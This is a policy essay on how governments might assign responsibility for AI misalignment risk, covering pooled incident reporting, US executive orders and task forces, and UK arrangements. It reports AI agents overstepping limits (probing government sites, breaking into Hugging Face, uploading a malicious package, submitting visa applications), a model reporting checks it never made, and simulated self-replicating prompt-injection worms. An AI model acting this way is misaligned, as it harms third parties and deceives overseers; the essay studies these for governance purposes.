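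Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop. After a poor first attempt, a version with better models and oversight did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish for the vending machine. The model, the people who set it up and the customers who talked it into bargains all contributed to those losses, so a rule that held only one of them responsible would miss the others.

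Responsibility is divided among regulators too. The AI Act splits enforcement between national market surveillance authorities and the EU's AI Office, and Gardhouse and colleagues think that agents will complicate the boundary and could delay intervention. Even with an office for general-purpose models, Europe still has to settle disputes about where that office's authority ends. A single accountable institution elsewhere would face the same problem at the limits of its own authority.

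### Weak signals spread over many agencies

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that were searching US government websites went beyond their instructions. Some found developer keys for accessing data at the Department of Education, but gathered only public information. Others took freely available information from the SEC and posted it elsewhere on the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI was concerned enough to warn the agencies. The SEC said the agents had accessed no nonpublic information, and the Department of Education said it had found no evidence of any impact on its website.

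Both replies were reassuring, but each dealt only with the agency's own site. Neither addressed whether one developer's models had come to exceed their instructions regularly. OpenAI was better placed to ask, because it knew about both cases and others. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that nine days earlier the company had disclosed six more incidents and introduced a process for employees to report safety issues.

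A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a shared view of incidents can help. Suppose eight regulators oversee products built on one model, and a defect in the model raises the average total to 12 incidents a year, spread evenly across the regulators. Each regulator can expect 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 incidents a year and investigates if it counts at least 5. If incidents occur independently and at a constant average rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of m, the chance of exactly k incidents is e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!.

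A regulator takes no action if it counts between 0 and 4 incidents. The chance of that is

e^(−1.5) × (1 + 1.5 + 1.125 + 0.5625 + 0.2109) ≈ 0.9814.

All eight take no action with probability 0.9814^8 ≈ 0.861. The chance that at least one of them investigates is therefore about 14%.

Now suppose that one body receives all the reports and investigates at 10. It expects 12, so its chance of counting 9 or fewer is

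e^(−12) × (1 + 12 + 12²/2! + … + 12⁹/9!) ≈ 0.242,

and it investigates with a probability of about 76%.

The pooled body has this advantage even though it is about as likely to raise a false alarm as the eight regulators together. If there would be 2 incidents a year in total without the defect, or 0.25 per regulator, the probability that a given regulator reaches 5 in a year by chance is about 6.6 in a million. The probability that at least one of the eight does is therefore roughly 5 in 100,000, and the probability that the pooled body reaches 10 by chance is almost the same.

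The result depends heavily on how the incidents are distributed and on how many of them people report.

| Situation | At least one of eight regulators investigates | The pooled body investigates |
|---|---|---|
| No defect, 2 incidents a year | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| Defect, 12 incidents spread evenly | 14% | 76% |
| Same defect, but people report only half the incidents | 0.8% | 8% |
| Defect, with all 10 extra incidents in one sector | 98% | 76% |

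A defect that appears in only one sector should be handled by that sector's regulator, which will probably notice it sooner than the pooled body. Under-reporting seriously weakens both arrangements and is a realistic worry because a victim may not notice an intrusion at all, as happened in Anthropic's tests.

The eight regulators could also lower their thresholds. If each investigated at 3 incidents, the chance that one of them would catch the evenly spread defect would rise to 82%, slightly better than pooling. But the chance of a false alarm would rise to 1.7% a year for each kind of fault. If the regulators watched for 1,000 kinds, they would open about 17 needless investigations every year, compared with one every 20 years or so at the original threshold.

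Pooling reports requires a shared database and someone to read it, but not necessarily a single regulator. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules. In a similar system for AI, every report would need to name the underlying model and its version.

### Harms with no sector

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, no sector regulator was responsible for protecting the company from AI developers' experiments, because it isn't a bank, a hospital or an airline. Other incidents that summer were similar. During the Anthropic tests, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers worldwide download Python code. Such a package could do damage in any industry that uses Python, which is nearly all of them.

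General laws still apply. A victim can sue, but only after the damage is done and only if it can identify a defendant, which Hugging Face at first could not. The FTC has begun to use consumer protection law against developers. Criminal law is less useful because the main American hacking statute punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission, and in a case of misalignment there may be no such person.

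Some harms could be spread across so many systems that even finding a victim to bring a case would be hard. On the day it announced the September pause, OpenAI also published research on self-replicating prompt injections. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. In OpenAI's simulations, a compromised agent copied the hidden instructions into its own output, where other agents read them and passed them on like a computer worm. OpenAI had seen no effect outside its simulated training and testing. If such a worm escaped, it could move from a travel company's agent to an accountant's and then to a school's, and each organisation's regulator could claim jurisdiction over a small part of the problem.

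The most severe form of loss of control, in which no human can direct a system, also falls outside any one sector. Scientists disagree about how likely it is. Hadfield notes that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, think AI poses existential risks that governments should address now, while LeCun dismisses such risks. A sector regulator has little reason to spend its budget on a disputed danger outside its field. It would also have trouble settling the dispute, because AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence.

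### Britain's financial regulators before 2008

In Britain, capable institutions have already shared a risk that none of them was fully responsible for. From 1997, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA) divided responsibility for the financial system under a memorandum of understanding. The FSA supervised individual firms, the Bank looked after the stability of the system, and the Treasury was responsible for the legal framework. A standing committee brought the three together.

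On paper, the Bank of England was responsible for systemic risk. But Parliament had moved banking supervision from the Bank to the Financial Services Authority (FSA) in 1998, which left the Bank with few tools to make banks safer before a crisis. It published warnings about the system, but it could not require a bank to hold more capital or borrow less.

The arrangement was tested in September 2007, when Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied on short-term borrowing from financial markets, could no longer raise enough money. News that it had asked the Bank of England for emergency support set off a run by depositors, which ended after the government guaranteed their savings. The House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in *The Run on the Rock* (January 2008) that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty as a regulator. The committee also criticised the three authorities' handling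 of the crisis and recommended a new deputy governor at the Bank to lead on financial stability.

The Turner Review, published in March 2009 by the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, found that the Bank had concentrated on inflation and had not acted on its analysis of financial risks, while the FSA had concentrated on individual firms. Neither had taken responsibility for the system as a whole. The review called this gap "underlap", a term it took from Paul Tucker of the Bank. In July 2010 the Treasury similarly concluded that no single institution had the responsibility, authority and powers to watch the whole system and respond. Parliament later abolished the FSA and gave a new Financial Policy Committee at the Bank a legal duty to tackle systemic risk, with powers to direct the other regulators.

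These reviews support the case for an owner, but less strongly than it first appears. The FSA was clearly responsible for supervising Northern Rock and did it badly, so having an owner was not enough. Ireland combined its central bank and financial regulator in one organisation in 2003, and its banks still collapsed. The American system had many more regulators and also failed. Bad assumptions about risk, which officials and bankers shared almost everywhere, probably mattered at least as much as how regulation was organised.

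The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Every British bank had a supervisor in 2007, even if nobody was properly supervising the financial system as a whole. A frontier developer has no equivalent supervisor for the safety of its training, so the gap in AI is wider. Systemic risk in finance also comes largely from connections between firms that may each look sound, whereas a misaligned model can be dangerous by itself. An agency could in principle find the fault by testing the model. Finally, central banks had dealt with panics for more than a century and knew how to lend in an emergency. Nobody has comparable experience with misalignment, so a new AI agency would have to develop its tools while using them.

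### Amending existing mandates

Supporters of sector regulation reasonably reply that if the FDA or a banking regulator lacks a power, the legislature can grant it, which is quicker and cheaper than building a new institution. In the United States, agencies could not do much to expand their powers by themselves. The AI Now Institute explains that the Supreme Court held in 2022 that agencies need clear authority from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance, and in 2024 ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. An agency that stretched an old definition to cover a training run would probably lose in court. Congress would have to write the new power explicitly, as it would for a new agency.

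The FDA supervises clinical trials long before a drug goes on sale because the research itself can hurt people. The same reasoning applies to AI training and internal deployment, since a model can break into other companies' computers before it is released. But Congress would have to decide which regulators to empower. If it gave every sector regulator authority over training, they could all demand changes to the same training run. If it chose only one, that agency would become responsible for the risk from training, whatever its name and original purpose.

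Amending existing laws works better when one model fails in many sectors. Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, for example, lets the Treasury designate outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England and the financial regulators can then set rules for the services those suppliers provide to the financial sector. Parliament could write similar laws for health and transport. A developer might then receive conflicting orders about the same model, so Parliament would also have to specify in those laws which regulator takes the lead.

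Weak signals are the easiest to deal with. A legislature could require agencies to record which model was involved in an incident, send the reports to a shared database and exchange confidential information. If people reported enough of the incidents, this would provide most of the benefit calculated above without changing who regulates what. The law would still have to name someone with the power to demand documents from the developer, who would investigate when the pooled count reached 10.

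Harms that belong to no sector are the hardest to cover by assigning each harm to an agency, because a legislature can assign only what it can describe. It could now make an agency responsible for prompt worms and attacks on software libraries, but no agency would be responsible for the next unexpected behaviour. A residual duty would avoid this by making one agency responsible for every serious AI harm that no other agency covers. That agency would need to understand frontier models, receive reports from all the sectors and be able to give orders to developers.

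## Coordination from the White House

Only Congress could give an American agency a residual duty of that kind. A president who cannot get such a law, or does not want one, can still try to coordinate the existing agencies. Coordination is quick to start and leaves each regulator in charge of the field it knows. Whether it can also handle a risk that begins outside all those fields depends on what the coordinator can make others do.

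### The tools of coordination

In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi studied what happens when Congress gives several agencies overlapping or interlocking duties, which they consider normal in American government. They often prefer coordinating agencies to merging them, because a merger is expensive and disruptive and may only move the old disputes inside one organisation. Freeman advised the White House on energy and climate policy in 2009 and 2010, so the article draws on practical experience and perhaps reflects some fondness for coordination.

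The simplest thing the White House can do is bring agencies together. Suppose the FDA, the FTC and the SEC each hold a few reports about the model that records checks it never made. If a White House official called a meeting, the three agencies might quickly recognise the pattern. But nobody would have to act on it, and the agencies might not be able to share all their evidence. The FDA's statute, for example, generally forbids it to reveal a manufacturer's trade secrets outside the health department.

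A president can also name a lead agency to set the timetable and divide the work, but that agency does not gain the others' legal powers. If the FDA led on the faulty model, it still could not order a brokerage to stop using the model. A duty to consult is similarly weak because an agency can hear another's objections and proceed anyway. Congress can strengthen the duty by requiring an agency to reply publicly to the other agency's comments or to get that agency's consent.

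The White House has more control over new regulations. A unit of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews agencies' significant rules before publication and can send them back. An executive order of February 2025 extended this review to independent agencies such as the SEC and the FTC. FINRA, as a private body, sends its rules to the SEC instead. OMB's reviewers can make two rules consistent or stop a bad one, but they cannot review a rule that no agency has written.

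OMB also assembles the president's budget request, so it can reward an agency that hires machine-learning specialists, though Congress makes the final decision. Some regulators, such as FINRA and the self-funding Federal Reserve, do not depend on the request.

Agencies can also divide responsibility by agreement. In 2019 the FDA and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) divided the oversight of meat grown from animal cells. The FDA supervises the cells while they grow, and the USDA takes over at harvest. This sensible division has a clear handover point and required no new statute. However, courts rarely enforce such agreements, and either agency can neglect them. They also give agencies no new powers, as Britain's financial authorities found before 2008.

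Joint rulemaking binds companies as well as agencies. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the road safety regulator issued joint standards for greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy, which let a carmaker satisfy both with the same fleet. This worked partly because both agencies already had authority over cars, and because burning less fuel emits less carbon dioxide. That same year, however, Congress told six financial regulators to write a joint rule on bankers' incentive pay within nine months. They proposed versions in 2011 and 2016 but finished neither. In 2024 four of them tried again, without the Federal Reserve or the SEC.

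### What the science office can order

Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. The office helps the Office of Management and Budget set priorities for federal research spending and runs interagency committees. It is small, with about $8 million from Congress in fiscal 2024 and many of its staff on loan from elsewhere in government.

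OSTP cannot write regulations for AI companies, demand their documents, fine them or stop a training run. It also cannot order the FDA to recall a device. The president can give instructions to agency heads, and OSTP can draft those instructions, but agency heads need legal authority to carry them out. In October 2022 the office published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which called for testing before deployment and ongoing monitoring afterwards. The Blueprint would have been useful as a regulation, but it stated that it was not binding.

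OSTP has more influence when agencies can use their own powers to carry out its advice. In August 2022 it asked agencies to make federally funded research papers free to read on publication, which they could require as a condition of their grants. No agency has comparable power over a frontier developer that pays for its own training.

The office answers to Congress in one respect, because the Senate confirms its director. It confirmed Michael Kratsios in March 2025 (House Science Committee hearing charter, 2026). A committee can therefore question the director in public about the office's advice, but it would be unfair to ask the director why a dangerous model was still running.

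### The biotechnology precedent

OSTP has coordinated the regulation of a new technology before. By the early 1980s, scientists could move genes between species, and the main American safeguards were National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines that bound only federally funded researchers. University of California scientists got permission under those guidelines to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. Opponents sued, and in 1984 a federal judge stopped the field trial because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. Companies planning similar products did not know whose approval they would need.

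A White House working group led by OSTP reviewed the existing laws and concluded that they were mostly adequate. In June 1986, OSTP published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It assigned foods and drugs to the FDA, plants that might be pests to the USDA, and pesticides and many new microbes to the EPA. If two agencies had authority over a product, the framework named a lead agency. An interagency committee, also under OSTP, would try to keep the scientific definitions consistent. Regulators were to judge a product by its characteristics and intended use, regardless of the genetic technique used to make it.

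For ordinary products this worked well. A drug made by altered bacteria went to the FDA, which already knew how to assess drugs. Other products fitted badly:

- **Grass.** The USDA's biotechnology rules covered plants that might be pests, and most early engineered plants qualified because developers used genetic material from plant pests to make them. The lawn company Scotts avoided such material when it made a bluegrass that tolerates weedkiller. In 2011 the USDA concluded that its rules did not apply, although nothing about the finished grass made it less likely to spread.
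- **Salmon.** No statute dealt with genetically engineered animals, so the FDA treated the DNA inserted into a fast-growing salmon as a veterinary drug. The developer opened its file in 1995 and received approval in 2015. In 2020 a federal court ordered the FDA to reconsider the environmental risks if the fish escaped, which is an odd responsibility for a drug regulator.
- **Mosquitoes.** The company Oxitec wanted to release altered mosquitoes in Florida to shrink the wild population. The FDA reviewed them as a veterinary drug too, and in 2016 it cleared the way for a trial. A year later it decided that mosquitoes meant only to reduce mosquito numbers were pesticides, and so belonged to the EPA. The release took place in 2021.
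- **Maize.** In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink, a maize that produced its own insecticide, for animal feed but not for human food, because it might cause allergies. Environmental and consumer groups found it in taco shells in 2000, and companies recalled hundreds of products. Federal investigators did not find that it had caused any of the allergic reactions that people reported. But the approval had relied on farmers and grain merchants keeping two kinds of maize apart, and the EPA did not supervise most of them.

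Repairs to the framework came slowly. The EPA finished its main rule for plants that make their own pesticides in 2001, and the FDA published guidance on engineered animals in 2009. In 2015 the White House told the three agencies to clarify their roles, and a full update of the framework followed in January 2017, more than thirty years after the original. The USDA rewrote its plant rules in 2020, but a federal court struck them down in December 2024. OSTP asked agencies to stretch or explain their statutes, but it could not write the animal law needed to regulate the salmon and the mosquitoes.

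In 2016, the National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that foods from engineered crops were less safe than conventional ones. Defenders of the framework can cite this good record, but it may be due more to the modest hazards of those crops than to how the agencies divided them up.

The comparison with AI is weakest on the framework's central principle, which is to judge the product and ignore the process. That is reasonable if inspectors can find the danger in the product. With misalignment, much of the evidence lies in the process, because a model's training records may explain behaviour that tests of the finished system miss. AI products also change faster, and deciding which agency should regulate a genetically engineered mosquito took longer than most AI models stay on the market.

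### Executive Order 14409, task by task

In 2026 the White House coordinated its agencies on AI mainly as a matter of cybersecurity. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns each task to a named official or group. The dates in the table come from *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the NSA is the National Security Agency.

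| Task | Who leads | Who else takes part | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect national security computer systems | Committee on National Security Systems | Nobody named | 2 July |
| Protect the Pentagon's systems | Defense secretary | Nobody named | 2 July |
| Protect civilian federal systems and extend defensive tools to states, hospitals, banks and utilities | Homeland Security, through CISA | OMB, national security adviser, National Cyber Director | 2 July |
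| Form a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | 2 July |
| Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | OMB | National Cyber Director, CISA | 2 July |
| Hire more cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | Nobody named | 1 August |
| Build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | 1 August |
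| Design a voluntary scheme for government access before release | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The same three | 1 August |
| Prosecute people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney General | Nobody named | No date |

The order does not mention the FDA, the FTC or the SEC. Kratsios, the science adviser and OSTP director, has only a consulting role, as does NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, which was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, has more experience testing commercial models for safety than the Treasury does.

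The access scheme applies to any "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting several officials, and the order does not list NIST among them. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

A model is covered if it has "advanced cyber capabilities", regardless of its tendency to misbehave. A model that fabricates medical checks would therefore not qualify if it were mediocre at hacking, even though an obedient model that excels at hacking would. Capability is still sensible to measure, because it is easier to test than a tendency and because a capable model can do more damage if it is misaligned. The models that broke into Hugging Face were strong hackers and would probably have qualified. But a hacking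 test measures what a model can do when asked, and those models broke in without being asked. The timing would not have helped either, since the attack happened during OpenAI's own tests.

The order also directs the Attorney General to pursue people who use AI to commit crimes, which similarly addresses misuse. A companion memorandum of 5 June comes closer to misalignment. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement protects the government as a customer but does not cover the rest of the market.

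The Congressional Research Service also found several gaps in the order. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to reveal the risks. The order did not define "covered frontier model" or make clear which organisations should do technical work such as building the tests. It provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027. Sensitive information about models would accumulate on federal computers, where it could attract attackers.

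The briefing describes the order as part of a wider shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. For misalignment, this shift matters more than the lack of funding, because a larger budget would have paid for more tests of hacking ability.

### Reviews of new models in practice

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. It also leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and the government soon used one. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took both models offline to comply, only days after launching them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press).

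By 24 June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for review, and the administration was pressing Meta to join them (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. The company said that it was acting at the government's request and that such a process should not "become the long-term default". On the same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but did not yet lift the restrictions on Fable 5.

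The administration gave OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The following week, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were now choosing which companies could see the newest models early. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The White House launched the cybersecurity clearinghouse the same week, about a fortnight after the order's deadline.

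In early August an official said that the voluntary framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the White House did not publish it. It was still secret more than a month later, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Large companies had read it by then, but most open-source developers had not, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In mid-October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

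Conner also wrote the article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposes much of what the administration does. In it, Conner argues that the president has set up a licensing system without authority from Congress. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits. Conner proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and review by the courts.

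"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June, when each company waited for officials before widening access, but it slightly overstates how the whole system works. No law requires a developer to submit a model, and a developer that refuses does not automatically lose the right to release it. A formal licence would in some ways be better for the developer, because it would come with published criteria and a decision that the company could challenge. As a modest improvement, Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials could keep the hacking tests classified while publishing a simpler threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether they faced a review.

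These events show that the federal government can get a frontier model withdrawn within days, without a new agency. But the concern behind them was that foreign users or criminals would exploit a powerful tool, not that the model was misaligned. And the order gave only a consulting role to the Commerce Department, which took the strongest action.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

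By September the administration also had to deal with models that misbehaved on their own. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, signed what the administration calls the White House Accord. Duball gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company promised to monitor the safety of its models, adopt internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and have a board committee review the results.

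Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more cautious at the same event, saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

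On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to "coordinate" the federal effort, as the Associated Press put it in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton chairs it, and the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries as members.

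The Force acted before it had formally met. A State Department spokesman had said that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. In response, the Force told AI companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their products (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned that late notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated". This instruction came much closer to addressing misalignment than anything in the June order.

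The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. This started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which ends on 12 February 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the members also divided up some of the work. Clayton and the National Cyber Director run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The president's science advisers are to write a report on AI risk that covers cybersecurity, biological risks, and "model control and accountability". The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

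On 3 December the Force and the six companies set deadlines for the accord. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

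An auditor with access to training runs might discover that a company's monitoring is weaker than its board believes, which no sector regulator currently checks. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and it can meet the deadline by signing a contract by December 31, whether or not the auditor ever sees anything important. Financial auditors at least work to standards that others write and regulators enforce. The AI companies are still writing their own minimum standards, a month after the auditors are due to be in place.

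### Whether the Force coordinates or owns

The Force is a coordinating body with unusually powerful members. Its authority comes from the president, and it can neither fine a developer nor order a model withdrawn, but its members can use the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's FTC was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and it could pursue a developer for deception if the developer publicly promised an audit and broke that promise. The Pentagon can put conditions in its contracts. These powers and the president's backing give the Force much more influence than OSTP had over biotechnology. Kratsios attended the December meeting but is not one of the Force's leaders.

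The Force has made more progress on detecting than on any of an owner's other five functions. If Michael's system works, it will collect developers' reports in one place. The other functions remain scattered or weak. The government's formal tests measure hacking, and the rules for developers are promises. The strongest known means of correction is export control, which belongs to the Commerce Department. It requires a foreign user or destination, so it would be poorly suited to a model that misbehaves inside its developer's own building in California.

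The arrangement falls furthest short on accountability for failure. Nobody on the Force has a legal duty to prevent loss of control. If a developer ignored the Force's warnings and a model caused serious damage, Congress could question Clayton, who could reasonably reply that the accord was voluntary and that each agency had used the powers it had. Clayton also runs the intelligence agencies, and the vice chairs have other full-time jobs.

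A coordinator may still be the right choice for a few months, while officials find out what powers they need. The Force's report is supposed to determine what the federal government is responsible for, so it could recommend that Congress give one agency the duty and the powers that the Force lacks.

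## Coordination from the British Cabinet Office

A British prime minister can abolish a department or move its work elsewhere without asking Parliament first, whereas an American president generally needs Congress to approve such changes. Andy Burnham used this freedom in July 2026 to bring AI policy into the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. New powers over companies still require an act of Parliament, and Britain has no such act for frontier AI developers.

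### Five principles and no new regulator

In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and gave them five principles to apply. The House of Commons science committee lists them in *Governance of AI* (2024). AI systems should be safe, secure and robust, treat people fairly, and be open enough to be understood. Somebody should be accountable for each system, and people should be able to challenge its decisions and obtain redress. The safety principle would cover most misalignment. But the principles had no legal force, and the regulators got no new powers. Ministers expected to later add a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles if regulators needed one.

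The white paper also proposed a central support function, which the government placed in the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its staff would watch how regulators applied the principles, keep a register of AI risks across the economy and look for risks that nobody covered. They could not order a regulator to cover a risk they found. In February 2024 the government added £10 million to improve regulators' skills.

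Some regulators were already coordinating among themselves. The competition, data protection and communications regulators formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined a year later. The forum does joint research, and in 2024 it began a pilot service that advised companies whose products more than one member regulated. It has no powers of its own. If a British bank and a British chatbot both used a model that reported checks it had never made, the financial and communications regulators could share their findings there. The medicines regulator is not a member, though it might see the same fault in a hospital scanner.

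Sunak's government did not rule out legislation but set demanding conditions for it: existing safeguards had to be inadequate, voluntary measures unlikely to work, and current legal powers insufficient. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* called this the policy version of "mañana". This is a little unfair, since a government should know what a law is for before passing it. But with misalignment, a serious accident might be the evidence that voluntary measures have failed.

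The Labour government elected in July 2024 agreed that AI needed its own legislation, said it would soon consult on binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, and planned to give UK AISI a statutory basis, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In June 2026 peers were still asking when the consultation would begin.

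### A department for every risk

Britain has a separate system for emergencies. The Cabinet Office coordinates a classified assessment of the main risks to the country and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. Under the lead government department model, each risk has one responsible department, which plans for the emergency, leads the response and organises the recovery. The health department leads on pandemics, for example, and the environment department on floods. If no department is an obvious fit, the Cabinet Office chooses one.

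Severe space weather is a helpful comparison for AI because a solar storm could damage power grids, satellites and aircraft systems at once. In December 2025, Starmer (2025), then prime minister, told Parliament that responsibility for this risk would move from the energy department to DSIT, which would coordinate preparations across government. DSIT would have to make sure that somebody had prepared the power grid, even though it did not run the grid itself.

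A lead department therefore falls short of being a single accountable owner, because it may have no power over the companies that create or carry the risk. Parliament can still question it, though. The model works less well in emergencies that affect everything. In July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the government should stop using lead departments for such emergencies and have the Cabinet Office lead instead. A severe loss of control over AI would probably be such an emergency, which is a good argument for handling it centrally.

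In early 2026 this system covered loss of control, but it was not obvious who led on it. An MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include it. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February that the 2025 edition treated AI as a chronic risk and that DSIT's AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He did not say whether the next national register would include them.

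Classifying AI as a chronic risk matters because the register treats chronic risks as long-term pressures, whereas it describes acute risks through specific scenarios that departments use to plan for emergencies. "Chronic" suits AI's gradual effects on employment or public trust, but it poorly describes an agent that takes tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

An MP also asked DSIT what mechanisms coordinated preparedness across government for loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in DSIT, replied on 5 March (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He described UK AISI's research into whether models could evade human control and whether they tended to misbehave, and mentioned the Alignment Project, which distributes up to £27 million for research on making AI systems follow people's goals. He named no committee, lead department or plan.

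This does not prove that there was no plan. Governments sometimes have good reasons to keep emergency arrangements secret, but Narayan did not cite secrecy. Research can make an accident less likely, while preparedness means knowing who would call the developer, who could disconnect a system and who would warn hospitals.

### The Lords debate of June 2026

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had twice introduced a private member's bill to create an "AI Authority". Despite its name, the body would mainly have coordinated existing regulators and looked for gaps between them. On 4 June 2026, Holmes opened a short debate on the case for an AI law covering every sector. Several speakers used the debate to argue about a single regulator (Hansard, 2026).

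Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, wanted one set of principles and preferably one regulator. The problems AI creates for lawyers, such as confidentiality, bias and automated decisions, also arise in other fields, so he thought it made little sense for each field to settle them separately. The Bishop of Hereford argued that the gravest risks were systemic and that safeguards should begin when companies develop AI. Lord Watson of Invergowrie made a similar point about Anthropic's Mythos model. Lord Clement-Jones cited the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that 89% of the public support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, though a government can't infer from that figure which risks the regulator should handle.

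On the other side, Lord Markham thought one regulator could not cover business, health, education, defence and the media. Lord Harper also opposed a single regulator but wanted a short law obliging existing ones to adopt common principles, similar to the duty ministers had held in reserve in 2023. Lord Young of Acton warned that compliance costs would favour large companies over small ones. He saw Anthropic's decision to let UK AISI test Mythos as proof that developers had commercial reasons to be careful.

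The two peers could both be right. Markham's objection is strong against a regulator for every use of AI, but much weaker against one that would supervise only how a few developers train and internally deploy frontier models. The common principles Thomas argues for would apply to banks and law firms, but not to a training run.

Young's example shows that a company may voluntarily share a model for testing, but not that it will act on the results. In a later exchange, reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer told the Lords that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos before their public launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The release may have been defensible, since skilled testers find some weakness in most models, but the decision was Anthropic's. The peer wanted UK AISI to have the power to delay or prevent a launch.

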